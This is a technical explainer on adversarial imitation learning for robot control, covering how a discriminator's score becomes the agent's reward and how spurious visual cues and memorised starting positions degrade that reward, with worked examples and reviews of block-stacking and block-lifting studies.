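# Spurious visual cues in adversarial imitation learning

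## How the discriminator's score becomes the reward, and how an irrelevant cue spoils it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an *expert* performing it. The expert might be a person steering a robot arm with a hand controller, an actor in a motion-capture suit, or another program. The learner is the *agent*, and the rule by which it chooses actions is its *policy*. The recordings are *demonstrations*. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstrations" only for recordings that include the expert's actions and call recordings of states alone "observations". Work on camera images often doesn't use the expert's actions, so here a demonstration means any expert recording, and an observation means whatever the sensors deliver at one moment, usually a camera frame.

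The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. It tends to need a lot of data, because small errors lead the agent into situations the expert never recorded, where the errors grow. Reinforcement learning instead lets the agent practise, adjusting its policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. But somebody has to supply the reward, and it is hard to write a formula that turns camera pixels into a high number when a robot has stacked two blocks and a low one otherwise. Adversarial imitation learning takes the reward from a classifier that separates expert behaviour from agent behaviour.

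*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the standard form of the method. GAIL is based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the agent replaces the image generator, and the second network, called the *discriminator*, outputs the probability D that an observation came from the expert.

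### The loop and the two rewards

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides the training loop into three steps. First, the agent acts with its current policy, and the system records the resulting data. Second, the discriminator trains as an ordinary two-class classifier to distinguish agent data from demonstrations. Third, a fixed formula converts the discriminator's output on each agent step into a reward, which a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to update the policy.

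Ho and Ermon's discriminator receives pairs of states and actions. Dropping the actions makes it possible to learn from an expert whose controls differ from the agent's. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who trained simulated robot arms from camera images, use this version. For an observation o, their discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{expert}}[\log D(o)]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(o))]$$

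The first term is largest when D is near 1 on expert frames, the second when D is near 0 on agent frames. (Some papers swap the labels. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), where the discriminator receives pairs of successive states, a high D means "agent", so D and 1−D change places in every formula.)

Two formulas for the reward are common. Żołna and colleagues use −log(1−D). The other, log D − log(1−D), equals the discriminator's *logit*, the unbounded score that the network computes before converting it to a probability. If ℓ is the logit, then D = 1/(1+e^−ℓ) and the first formula becomes log(1+e^ℓ), which approaches zero as ℓ becomes more negative and approaches ℓ as ℓ becomes more positive.

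Chirra and colleagues list the first as GAIL's reward and the second as that of AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), but implementations don't always follow this distinction. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), for example, uses the raw logit for both. The choice also determines the reward's sign, which matters when episodes can end early, because an agent that receives negative reward at every step does best by finishing quickly.

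The logit has a clean meaning when the discriminator is ideal. Suppose observation o has density p_E(o) in the expert's data and p_A(o) in the agent's, with equal amounts of each. At that observation the objective is p_E log D + p_A log(1−D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = p_E/(p_E + p_A), and the logit is then

$$\ell(o)=\log\frac{p_E(o)}{p_A(o)}$$

A frame ten times as common in the expert's data as in the agent's gets a logit of log 10, about 2.3, while a frame equally common in both gets 0.

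These formulas don't refer to the task. Ho and Ermon prove that, without regularisation, the procedure they start from yields a policy whose *occupancy measure* equals the expert's. The occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy runs through, with no weighting by importance. Matching all of it comes close to doing the task when an engineer has picked a few joint angles as the state, but when the state is a camera image, it also means matching details irrelevant to the task, such as a lamp in the corner.

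### Features that bear on the task and features that don't

Żołna and colleagues divide the features a discriminator can use into two sets. A *task-relevant feature* is a property of the observation that reflects progress on the task, such as the height of the block that the robot should lift. A *spurious feature*, or spurious cue, distinguishes expert data from agent data but is irrelevant to the task. A discriminator that classifies well by relying on spurious features has found a *shortcut*. The training data contain no labels for the two kinds of feature, and the classification loss is equally low whichever kind the discriminator uses.

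Spurious cues get into the data in two different ways. One is a systematic difference between the expert's recordings and the agent's. Żołna and colleagues created such a difference by changing the colour of the robot's gripper between the two sets, to imitate the scratches and wear that a real robot collects after the demonstrations are finished. More expert data will not remove the difference, because every expert frame carries it and so would any new demonstration recorded on the same machine.

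The discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, there are only 100 starting arrangements of the objects on the table, and a large enough network can store them all and label everything else "agent". It can do this even if the expert's and the agent's arrangements come from exactly the same distribution, in which case starting position has no predictive value in the long run. Żołna and colleagues found that their baseline discriminators memorised the arrangements of blocks that were irrelevant to the task. Such a discriminator would mislabel a new demonstration as "agent", because its starting arrangement is not one of the 100.

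Żołna and colleagues argue that ordinary regularisation, such as weight penalties or dropout, won't fix memorisation, even though memorisation looks like overfitting, because the discriminator must use block positions in the image to give a useful reward, but it uses the wrong blocks. They think strong regularisation could make the problem of systematic differences worse. A gripper's colour is often easier to learn than the progress of a grasp, so a penalty on complexity favours the colour.

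Cues also differ in whether the agent can affect them. An *uncontrollable cue*, such as the brightness of the camera image or the starting position of a block, stays the same whatever the agent does. A *controllable cue* responds to the agent's actions. An example is the pose of the arm when a human operator habitually holds the elbow high, though the task doesn't require it.

### What an uncontrollable cue does to the arithmetic

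The log-ratio makes it possible to work out the damage. Split an observation into a task-relevant part r and a spurious part c, and suppose the two are independent within the expert's data and also within the agent's. The densities then factor, and the ideal logit becomes a sum:

$$\ell(o)=\log\frac{p_E(r)}{p_A(r)}+\log\frac{p_E(c)}{p_A(c)}$$

The left-hand term is the useful reward. The right-hand term is the cue's contribution, which the agent cannot change if the cue is outside its control. Independence is an idealisation. Without independence, the right-hand term becomes a ratio of conditional densities, p_E(c|r)/p_A(c|r), and the cue's contribution changes with the stage of the task. This happens with arm pose but mostly not with camera brightness.

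In an example with invented numbers, the agent improves and the relevant term rises from 0 to 2. In one case there is no irrelevant cue. In the other, the agent's camera is slightly darker than the expert's, which adds −6 to the logit on every agent frame. A shift of this size means that level of brightness is about 400 times as common in the agent's data as in the expert's.

| Relevant term | Cue term | Logit | D | −log(1−D) | log D − log(1−D) |
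|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 2 |
| 0 | −6 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4 |

The agent has improved by the same amount in both cases, but its reward under −log(1−D) rises by 1.43 without the cue and by only 0.016 with it, roughly a ninetieth as much. This is because the slope of −log(1−D) with respect to the logit is D, so the reward responds least to improvement when the discriminator is most confident that the frame came from the agent.

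How much this matters in practice depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. When ℓ is very negative, log(1+e^ℓ) is almost the same as e^ℓ, so with a perfectly constant cue of −6 the reward is close to the exponential of the relevant term, divided by about 400. This tiny reward still rises about sevenfold between the last two rows of the table, and an algorithm that rescales its rewards could make it usable. The problem is worse in the set-up of Żołna and colleagues. Their agents learn from a memory that holds expert frames alongside their own, and the same cue that pushes the agent's rewards towards zero pushes the expert's up, so rescaling both by the same factor would not restore the differences among the agent's rewards. Their algorithm also estimates future reward on a grid of 21 values between −50 and 150, which lie about 10 apart. At their discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward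 of 0.018 per step adds up to only 1.8 over an endless episode. The grid can represent averages between its points, so the information isn't strictly lost, but it is small compared with everything else the network is fitting.

If the cue separates the two data sets completely, the example's −6 becomes minus infinity. An ideal discriminator then outputs D = 0 on every agent frame, so the reward −log(1−D) is zero however well the agent performs. GAIL's objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and ranges from 0 when they are identical to log 2 when they don't overlap. If the cue's values never overlap between the two data sets and the agent can't change them, the divergence is log 2 for every policy, so the agent can't reduce it by changing its behaviour.

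### Why the raw logit may not help

In the last column of the table, where the reward is log D − log(1−D), the cue lowers both values by 6 and leaves the gap of 2 unchanged. If episodes have a fixed length, a constant shift doesn't change which policy is best. This suggests that one could use the raw logit as the reward and ignore the problem.

That works for the ideal discriminator, which by definition has both density ratios right. A trained network has only what it learned from its gradients. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the logit has size D for an agent frame and 1−D for an expert frame. In the example, once the network has picked up on the darker camera, D on an agent frame falls from 0.5 to 0.0025, so the frame's effect on the network's weights becomes about 200 times weaker. The effect of expert frames shrinks too, because the cue has pushed their D towards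 1. The network now classifies every frame correctly, and hardly any signal remains for learning the height of the block. It may therefore never have learned the function that would produce the formula's gap of 2.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this effect *gradient starvation*. It describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs on images altered so that light intensity revealed the label. The network classified altered training and test images perfectly but failed completely on real ones. Whiskers and outlines were still in the pictures, but the network learned only light intensity, which was a far more frequent cue.

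*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a cleaner demonstration and a proof. In the demonstration, a small network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first no straight line can separate the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. After the points are shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, by a margin of only 0.1, and the network uses only that coordinate. Training for longer did not bring the curved boundary back, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, or a different optimiser or architecture.

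The accompanying theorem shows that when a network is trained on two features whose learning is coupled, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem applies to a very wide network, which behaves almost linearly in its weights, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay.

The theorem assumes a fixed data set, so it doesn't apply directly to adversarial imitation, where the agent's half of the discriminator's data changes with every policy update. However, the mechanism behind the theorem comes only from the shape of the cross-entropy loss, which GAIL's discriminator also uses.

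Żołna and colleagues also tested the limiting case, in which the discriminator exploits a cue perfectly. They replaced the discriminator with an "oracle" that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. On a plain block-lifting task, agents trained with the oracle eventually scored about half as much as agents trained with the team's own method. With irrelevant blocks added to the table, the oracle-trained agents averaged under 5 out of a possible 200. Agents on the plain task learned something even though their own actions were never rewarded, probably because the shared memory also held expert frames with a reward of 1, so states resembling the expert's were still valued. An agent that learned only from its own experience would not have had that help.

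### Cues that vary, and cues the agent can chase

The constant cue discussed so far flattens the reward. Many other cues, such as starting positions or daylight in a real laboratory, vary from one episode to the next and make the reward noisy.

Suppose the cue term is −6 in one episode and −2 in another, where the light happens to resemble the expert's. Under −log(1−D), an agent doing well in the first episode (relevant term 2) earns 0.018 per frame, while an agent doing badly in the second (relevant term 0) earns 0.13, seven times as much. Using the raw logit as the reward doesn't fix this, because the first agent gets −4 per frame and the second gets −2. Over a 200-step episode, the length Żołna and colleagues use for evaluation, the difference in light lowers the first agent's total reward by 800, and its better behaviour adds back at most 400.

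Reinforcement learning algorithms can partly correct for this. Most of them estimate how much reward a situation should bring and evaluate actions against that estimate. If the network making the estimate receives the same image as the discriminator, it can learn to predict less reward in lighting that lowers the discriminator's score. But it also has to learn this from the data, while the discriminator keeps changing.

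A cue the agent can control does a different kind of damage, because the reward then gives the agent a clear signal to reproduce the cue rather than do the task. If the elbow-high pose adds several points to the logit and a partly successful grasp adds half a point, the agent will raise its elbow, even if that gets in the way of the grasp. The reinforcement learning algorithm is working as it should, since the pose earns more reward.

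A controllable cue tends to stop affecting the reward once the agent learns to match it. When the agent holds its elbow as the expert does, p_E(c) and p_A(c) coincide, the log-ratio goes to zero, and the discriminator must rely on some other difference. By then, the agent has spent training on an irrelevant detail. The agent can't remove a brightness difference this way because it doesn't control brightness.

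This helps explain why GANs produced good images years before adversarial imitation worked well from pixels. An image generator sets every pixel that its discriminator receives, so it can control every cue. If the real photographs are slightly brighter, for example, it can make its images brighter. A robot arm can change only the part of the picture it can reach. Żołna and colleagues suggest this as a reason why spurious associations "may be more severe" in motor control, but they don't test it. A generator also receives the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel, which gives it a direction in which to change the image. The agent gets only a single number per step and has to find out by trial and error what changed it.

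### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

Early in training, the agent performs so badly that the discriminator can easily tell it from the expert by task-relevant behaviour alone. For example, the block usually leaves the table in the expert's recordings and never does in the agent's. The discriminator may use this difference, a spurious cue, or both. As the agent improves, its task-relevant behaviour becomes more like the expert's and less useful for telling the two apart. Żołna and colleagues point out that the discriminator must then rely on spurious features to stay accurate, which makes the reward uninformative and degrades the agent's performance.

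The sum of two log-ratios leads to the same result. As p_A(r) approaches p_E(r), the relevant term goes to zero for every r. Adversarial imitation is supposed to end this way, with D = 0.5 everywhere. If the agent then slips, a difference reappears, and the discriminator picks it up quickly because gradients are large when D is near 0.5. With an uncontrollable cue in the data, the relevant term still goes to zero, but D never gets near 0.5, and all the discriminator's remaining accuracy comes from the cue. If the agent slips now, the difference still reappears in the data, but the discriminator already classifies the frames that show it with near certainty, so they contribute almost nothing to its training.

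An imitation run can therefore fail in two ways. If the discriminator learns the shortcut early, the agent never gets a usable reward and its learning curve stays flat. If the discriminator learns task-relevant features first, the agent improves for a while, then stalls or gets worse. The second failure is easy to mistake for the general instability of adversarial training.

### When images are as good as states

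Imitation from pixels can still work. In *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018) give a condition under which discriminating images is equivalent to discriminating the underlying states (joint angles and velocities). The condition is that the mapping g, which renders a state s as an image I, is *injective*, meaning that two different states never produce the same image.

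The proof starts from the ideal discriminator, which depends only on the ratio of the agent's density to the expert's. Passing from images to states multiplies each density by the same factor, a Jacobian determinant that describes how g stretches the space around that state. This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the ratio for states. The image discriminator and the state discriminator therefore give identical outputs.

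They also list cases where injectivity fails. An object can hide the robot, so the robot's state can change without changing the image. In a three-dimensional scene, something can move along the camera's axis while growing just enough that its projection stays the same. They consider these cases rare, and their results on simulated control tasks are decent but uneven. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, their method scored 5606 with 25 demonstration videos, about the same as the 5597 of ordinary GAIL, which had access to true states and actions. With a single video, it scored 2506 against GAIL's 5674. On the one-legged Hopper, it scored lower than GAIL at every number of demonstrations, for example 2812 against 3734 with 25.

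For spurious cues, the important assumption is that expert and agent images come from the *same* g, which is why the factor cancels. Chaudhury and colleagues note that the rendering can depend on camera angle, the agent's body and other objects in the scene. If somebody moves the camera slightly, changes the lighting or repaints the gripper between recording the demonstrations and training the agent, there are two mappings, g_E and g_A. Both can be injective, preserving every detail of the state, and still may have no image in common. The same joint angles then produce different images for the expert and the agent, and the discriminator can separate them perfectly even when the behaviour is identical.

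Even when the condition holds fully, the guarantee is limited. It makes images equivalent to the whole state, which in a real scene includes the irrelevant block and its position. It also applies only to an ideal discriminator with unlimited data, which would gain nothing from memorising 100 starting positions.

### Near-perfect discrimination without any images

A discriminator can also separate agent from expert very easily when its input contains no images. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured this for *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a form of adversarial imitation for physically simulated characters. AMP's discriminator receives pairs of successive body states, each giving the limbs' positions, rotations and velocities. The task was walking, with 74 motion-capture clips as the expert data.

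They trained the policy on 0.5 million, 2 million or 5 million samples, froze it, and then retrained the discriminator to tell the frozen policy's motions from the clips. The discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations. Its output D on the policy's motions dropped towards zero, and so did the gradient of D with respect to the discriminator's input. A policy can learn little from such a discriminator, because if every action brings nearly the same reward, the expected policy update is nearly zero. If the reward is log D, as in their formulation of AMP, a D close to zero gives very large negative rewards and erratic updates.

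In a companion experiment, they stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the fixed policy varied widely from one rollout to the next. They varied less the longer the policy had trained, which fits the idea that the two distributions were coming to overlap.

Diwan and colleagues take the perfect accuracy to mean that the two distributions stay apart "even after sufficient training", but their full runs on the walking task use 60 million samples, and the best policy in this test had completed a twelfth of that. It may have walked badly, in which case the discriminator was right to separate it from the expert and needed no spurious feature to do so. Even at the end of the full runs, the AMP walkers were far jerkier than the expert, with a root-body jerk of 736 m/s³ against 130, which is a real difference in how they walk.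 Retraining a discriminator against a frozen policy is also a harsher test than ordinary training, in which the policy changes after every round and the discriminator has little time to become perfect.

In the experiment, a few dozen iterations on body states were enough for the discriminator to separate the policy's motion from the demonstrations, and a camera image contains many more differences it could use. The experiment doesn't explain why AMP still works. AMP's final pose error on walking was 0.51, the same as for the non-adversarial method Diwan and colleagues were proposing, and AMP did better on several other motions. They suggest that constant change in the discriminator's input may keep it from settling into perfect separation, but say the question is still open.

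## Block stacking: hiding arm pose and shrinking the discriminator

A discriminator can't use a cue that is missing from its input, and a very small discriminator may be unable to learn a complicated cue that is there. Two DeepMind studies from 2018 tested these remedies on the same task, teaching a simulated Jaco arm (six joints and three fingers) to stack one block on another.

### Object positions without the arm

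In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a policy that uses a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and the arm's joint readings to set nine joint velocities 20 times a second. For each of six tasks, a person steered the simulated arm with a 3D motion controller and recorded 30 demonstrations in less than half an hour.

The policy received images because it will later run on a real robot, where the blocks' exact coordinates aren't available. The discriminator received simulator state instead, because it is only needed during training, which took place in a physics simulator that exposes the position of everything in the scene.

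Zhu and colleagues found that including the arm's state made the discriminator focus on irrelevant aspects of the controller's behavior, which harmed the policy. They masked the arm and kept the objects. For stacking, this left six numbers, a three-dimensional displacement from the gripper to each of the two blocks. Subtracting one displacement from the other gives the blocks' relative position, which is enough to tell whether they are stacked. The six numbers don't determine the elbow's position, because the arm can bring its gripper to the same spot in many poses.

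The paper doesn't identify the irrelevant aspects, but the recording method suggests a candidate. The human operator moved the gripper, and a position controller converted those commands into joint motion, whereas the policy sets each joint's velocity directly. The two could easily reach the same block with their joints arranged differently. A discriminator with access to the joints would then reward the agent for copying the position controller's typical joint arrangements, which are a controllable cue in the sense used earlier.

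The agent's reward was a mixture:

$$r=\lambda\,r_{\text{GAIL}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{task}}$$

Here r_GAIL is −log(1−D), capped at 10, and r_task depends on the stage the agent has reached. In stacking, the agent receives 0.125 per step once the gripper has reached the orange block, 0.25 while the block is in the air, and 1 when it rests on the pink block. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well. They also started many training episodes from states taken from the demonstrations, so the agent could practise the end of the task before it mastered the beginning.

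To find out which parts of the method mattered, they changed one component at a time on the stacking task. The agents that learned to stack had average returns above 400. The others, which the paper says learned only to lift, had average returns between 200 and 300. The agent whose discriminator received the full arm state was in this lower group.

That group also contained the agent trained on the task reward alone. The agent with the arm unmasked therefore performed about as well as one with no discriminator, which suggests that the imitation reward was contributing very little towards stacking. The agent trained on the imitation reward alone was also in the lower group, even though its discriminator had the mask, so masking made the imitation reward useful but not sufficient on its own.

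The ablation is fairly coarse evidence because a low score on this task can have causes other than spurious cues. An agent that learned its value function (the estimate of future reward) from pixels instead of simulator state also dropped into the lower group. The description "only learned to lift" is also slightly oversimplified. At 0.25 per step, holding a block in the air for a whole 500-step episode earns 125, so agents averaging 200 to 300 must have stacked some of the time, unless the plotted returns use a different scale from the listed rewards.

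Adding the agent's actions to the discriminator's input made no difference to which group an agent fell into. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because the actions are joint velocities, which should also reveal a difference in control style. Perhaps pose was the stronger cue because it persists from frame to frame, while a single velocity reading is weak evidence of who is in control, but the ablation doesn't test this.

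### What a mask can leave out

Masking requires someone who knows which features matter. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that choosing the features was intuitive in practice and that results weren't very sensitive to the exact choice, as long as the features carried enough information about the task.

It is easy to leave something relevant out of the discriminator's inputs, as Zhu and colleagues did for block lifting. The listed feature is the displacement from gripper to block, which is the same whether the gripper holds the block on the table or in the air, so the discriminator can't use it to detect whether the lift has happened. The task reward had to supply that information. Lifting was also the one task where plain reinforcement learning did as well as the full method. Zhu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the shortness of the task, but a discriminator with no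 measure of height would have added little anyway.

Another task was to sort toy planes into a green box and toy cars into a red one. The discriminator received the displacements from the gripper to the nearest plane and the nearest car, and no information about the boxes. It could therefore reward the agent for approaching toys as the expert did, but not for putting them in the right box.

An incomplete input doesn't always make imitation fail, though. In the pouring task, the discriminator received the positions of the mug and the container but not the mug's tilt, and pouring was the only task where imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone. Zhu and colleagues explain that a controller can complete this task by producing behaviour that looks like the demonstrations. Starting some episodes in the middle of a recorded pour probably helped too.

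On a real Jaco arm, with no further training, the stacking policy succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and lifted the block in 16. These trials did not use the discriminator, so they did not require the simulator state it takes as input. Training on the real arm would require a separate system to track every object included in that input.

### A discriminator with 128 parameters

Reed, Aytar and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary*, wanted to learn stacking from video demonstrations without choosing object features by hand. They shrank the discriminator to a single layer and placed it on features that it does not train. If φ(o) is the list of feature values for an image o, the logit is

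$$\ell(o)=w\cdot\phi(o)+b$$

and training the discriminator changes only the weights w and the constant b. The discriminator can raise or lower the importance of a feature, but it can't build a new detector for a scratch on the gripper.

They tried three sources of features:

- *Value-network features* come from the hidden layers of the network that estimates the agent's future reward. That network learns from rewards, so its features should describe the parts of the image that help to predict them.
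- *Contrastive predictive coding* (CPC) trains an encoder on a guessing game. Given the frames so far, the encoder must pick out the code of a true later frame from among decoys. It needs neither rewards nor labels.
- *Random projections* compress the image into a shorter list of numbers using weights that were set at random and never trained.

The method stacked the blocks in 94% of attempts with a sparse task reward, given only for success, and in 55% without any task reward. Behavioural cloning, which also had access to the expert's actions, succeeded in about 29%. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone failed to learn the task, so the discriminator evidently helped.

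Discriminators trained directly on pixels failed. Adding layers on top of the fixed features made the results worse, and a discriminator with as few as 128 parameters worked. A linear layer needs about that many to score 128 numbers, one weight for each.

Small size alone doesn't explain why some discriminators worked and others failed. Zhu and colleagues used a discriminator with hidden layers of 100 and 64 units, which comes to roughly 7,000 parameters on the six stacking inputs. That is more than fifty times as many as Reed and colleagues' smallest, yet it worked because the inputs contained hardly anything irrelevant. A tiny discriminator is needed when the input still includes the whole scene.

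### Which cues a small discriminator can still use

A small discriminator offers some protection against memorisation. A linear classifier with 128 weights can fit almost any labelling of up to about 256 unrelated points, but this ability drops quickly with more points (Thomas Cover proved this in the 1960s). A few dozen demonstrations contain thousands of frames, so the classifier can't memorise them individually.

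The frames of one episode share a starting arrangement, so 100 demonstrations are closer to 100 data points than to thousands. But the agent adds new starting positions with every episode, and the classifier has to separate all of them from the demonstrations, so using only 128 features should still limit how much it can memorise. A longer feature list weakens this limit. Żołna and colleagues later tested discriminators that used random features and value-network features, with unused blocks on the table.

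Shrinking the discriminator gives much less protection against a systematic difference between the two data sets, such as a darker camera. If brightness consistently shifts the features in one direction, even a linear classifier can find that direction and use it to separate the data.

A 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels. If the agent's camera lowers every pixel by b, the image moves a distance of √4096 × b, or 64b. A scratch that lowers 16 pixels by the same amount moves it √16 × b, or 4b. A random linear projection roughly preserves the relative sizes of these shifts, so the darker camera still produces a shift about 16 times as large as the scratch does. The discriminator can easily detect the camera's shift if the lighting is otherwise steady. A block that covers 16 pixels is at the same disadvantage as the scratch, so the feature that matters may be harder to recover than the lighting.

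Value-network features have a different weakness. They leave out brightness only as long as it doesn't help predict reward. Once the discriminator gives lower rewards to darker images, training favors value-network features that represent brightness, and the discriminator can then use the cue because it takes those features as input. A task reward limits this feedback by giving the value network something else to predict. Without one, the network learns only from classifier-derived rewards, which might account for part of the drop from 94% to 55%, though the loss of information about success might also contribute.

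What a CPC encoder represents depends heavily on where the decoy frames come from. If they come from other episodes, the encoder can often pick out the true later frame by its lighting or the position of an unused block, which stay the same throughout an episode, so it tends to keep those details. Taking decoys from the same episode makes such details useless for telling the frames apart, and the encoder is less likely to represent them.

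The single-layer design is still reasonable because it removes a large class of shortcuts, those that a network has to construct from raw pixels. The stacking results suggest that these shortcuts caused most of the harm in Reed and colleagues' scene. But that scene was simulated, and in a simulation the camera and gripper don't change between recording and training unless somebody changes them.

### Estimating the robot's state from video

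Zhu and colleagues got a compact input from the simulator. Real video comes without a simulator, but a network can learn to estimate the robot's state from the images. Karnan, Torabi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer*, put such a network between the camera and the discriminator. They designed their method, VGAIfO-SO, to reduce the amount of practice an agent needs, not to remove spurious cues. On the one-legged Hopper, they found that learning from video took more than three times as many steps as learning from the expert's joint angles and velocities.

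The estimating network, or *state observer*, takes three consecutive frames and outputs the robot's joint angles and velocities. Its training data cost nothing extra. As the agent practises, the system records both the camera image o and the agent's true state s, and the observer S minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[(S(o)-s)^2\big]$$

The system then freezes the observer for the rest of the round and applies it to both the expert's video and the agent's. The discriminator receives pairs of successive estimated states, not the images. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy, and the next round begins with more data for the observer.

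The squared-error target serves the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' mask, since a change in the background can reach the discriminator only by disturbing the estimate of the joints. But the estimate contains only the robot's own pose and motion, which is the information Zhu and colleagues removed, and it leaves out objects. This suits locomotion, where the task is to move the limbs properly, but not stacking, where arm pose was a distraction from the position of the blocks. Karnan and colleagues tested only locomotion and similar control tasks, and they note that manipulation would require adding object poses to the state. The observer would then need training images with known object positions, which a real robot's joint sensors don't supply.

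Across six simulated tasks, with two million training steps and ten random seeds, VGAIfO-SO did better than a method whose discriminator received images directly. It came close to a method with access to the expert's true states on two pendulum-balancing tasks and Hopper, but a gap remained on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Karnan and colleagues also found that using estimated states for both the expert and the agent worked better than using the agent's true states, which were available, alongside estimates for the expert, whose true states were not. They report this only as an empirical result, but a natural explanation is that the discriminator can use estimation error to separate exact readings from a network's guesses, whatever the robot is doing. Passing both data sets through the same observer removes most of that difference.

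The observer doesn't remove every spurious cue. It trains only on the agent's frames, so it is likely to make larger errors on the expert's, especially early on, when the two behave very differently. Karnan and colleagues measured the error on the expert's frames and found that it started high and fell during training. They also assume that the expert's and agent's videos share the same viewpoint and appearance. If the camera moved between the two sets of videos, the observer could misjudge the joints in every expert frame in the same direction, and that consistent error would give the discriminator information about the camera's position.

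An imitation reward can be poor even when the input is compact and exact. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a tabletop game in which a player moves a peg to strike a ball. Its GAIL discriminator received low-dimensional states and actions, one moment at a time. Training was numerically stable, with the discriminator's loss at about 0.68 (guessing gives 0.69) and its accuracy at 55–60%, but the agent played badly. Probing the discriminator showed that its logit fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. The discriminator had therefore learned a task-relevant feature, that experts stay close to the ball.

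An agent can stay close to the ball without playing well, and a discriminator that receives only single moments can't use the history of a rally to judge it. *KlaskTron-IL* also suggests that the discriminator may have separated expert from agent by the size of their actions alone. Its low accuracy doesn't rule this out, because training froze the discriminator at times, depending on its accuracy on the agent's data.

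### Frozen features from large vision models

Reed and colleagues had to take their features from networks trained on the task itself or from networks with random weights. General-purpose image encoders, trained on very large collections of pictures, are now another option. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) puts a small discriminator on top of a frozen encoder of this kind and uses the discriminator's logit as a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent is an image generator and the "expert" data are real images, so the set-up is close to GAIL, although it involves no robot.

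The experiments compared seven encoders, including versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP. With every encoder except the older InceptionV3, training with the discriminator brought the generated images closer to real ones in the feature space of every encoder tested, not just the one that supplied the reward. Results differed little among those six. In a separate comparison of discriminator designs, a discriminator trained from scratch, as in Reed and colleagues' stacking experiments, performed worst.

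The result transfers to robots only in part, because a robot, unlike an image generator, can't correct the brightness of its images. Whether a frozen encoder would hide a brightness cue from a robot's discriminator depends on what the encoder represents. DINOv2 is trained to give similar codes to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture, which may weaken a lighting cue. But a good general-purpose encoder should register an extra block on the table, since it isn't trained to ignore objects that are irrelevant to this task. A linear discriminator could then easily use the block's position.

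Other recent methods use large pretrained models and drop the comparison between expert and agent. *NIL* (2025) uses no discriminator, citing the tendency of discriminators to overfit quickly as one reason, and bases its reward on pretrained video-generating models and direct comparison of videos. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network on image embeddings and a written description of the goal to rank states in the same order as a known reward function. A brightness difference between two cameras doesn't help with that ranking unless brightness varies with progress on the task. But the training data must include rewards, which adversarial imitation doesn't need.

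## Block lifting with distractors: a discriminator that memorises starting positions

When an imitation run on camera images fails, the learning curve doesn't show why. The scene may be too complicated for the networks, the reinforcement learning may be unstable, or the discriminator may have found a shortcut. Żołna and colleagues ran a series of block-lifting experiments that largely separate these explanations.

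Żołna and colleagues released their work as a preprint in 2019 and presented a paper on it at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2020. The preprint reports the lifting scores, a test on held-out demonstrations and a test with extra classifier heads. It also reports a test with a fixed reward, for which a later version gives the same results but a different interpretation.

The robot is a simulated Sawyer arm over a workspace 35 centimetres square. Two cameras in front of it each produce images of 64 by 64 pixels. Ten times a second, the policy sets the velocity of the hand and opens or closes the gripper. A person recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a 3D motion controller. An agent scores one point for every step on which the task is solved, which here means that a red cube is lifted. An evaluation episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds, so an agent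 that scores 165 lifts the cube within about 3.5 seconds and keeps it up. Agents that learned from a discriminator never received this score as a reward.

### Two blocks that nobody has to move

In *lift alone*, the red cube is the only object on the table. *Lift distracted* adds a blue block and a green one without changing the task. The preprint compares its proposed method, TRAIL, with behavioural cloning, GAIL, two GAIL variants with a tiny discriminator on features it doesn't train, and GAIL with actor early stopping, which restarts an episode before successful behaviour fills the agent's data. TRAIL combines early stopping with a constraint that prevents the discriminator from distinguishing expert from agent on the first ten frames of an episode. All the discriminators were trained on randomly distorted images.

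Every method did satisfactorily on *lift alone*. With the extra blocks, behavioural cloning scored about the same, while the GAIL baselines got worse. Over the first 12 hours of training, the best score of GAIL with early stopping was about 165 on *lift alone* and about 30 on *lift distracted*. TRAIL's best scores were about 155 and 180. Two useless blocks are unlikely to make lifting easier, so a 25-point difference probably means little here, but GAIL's drop of about 135 points is far larger.

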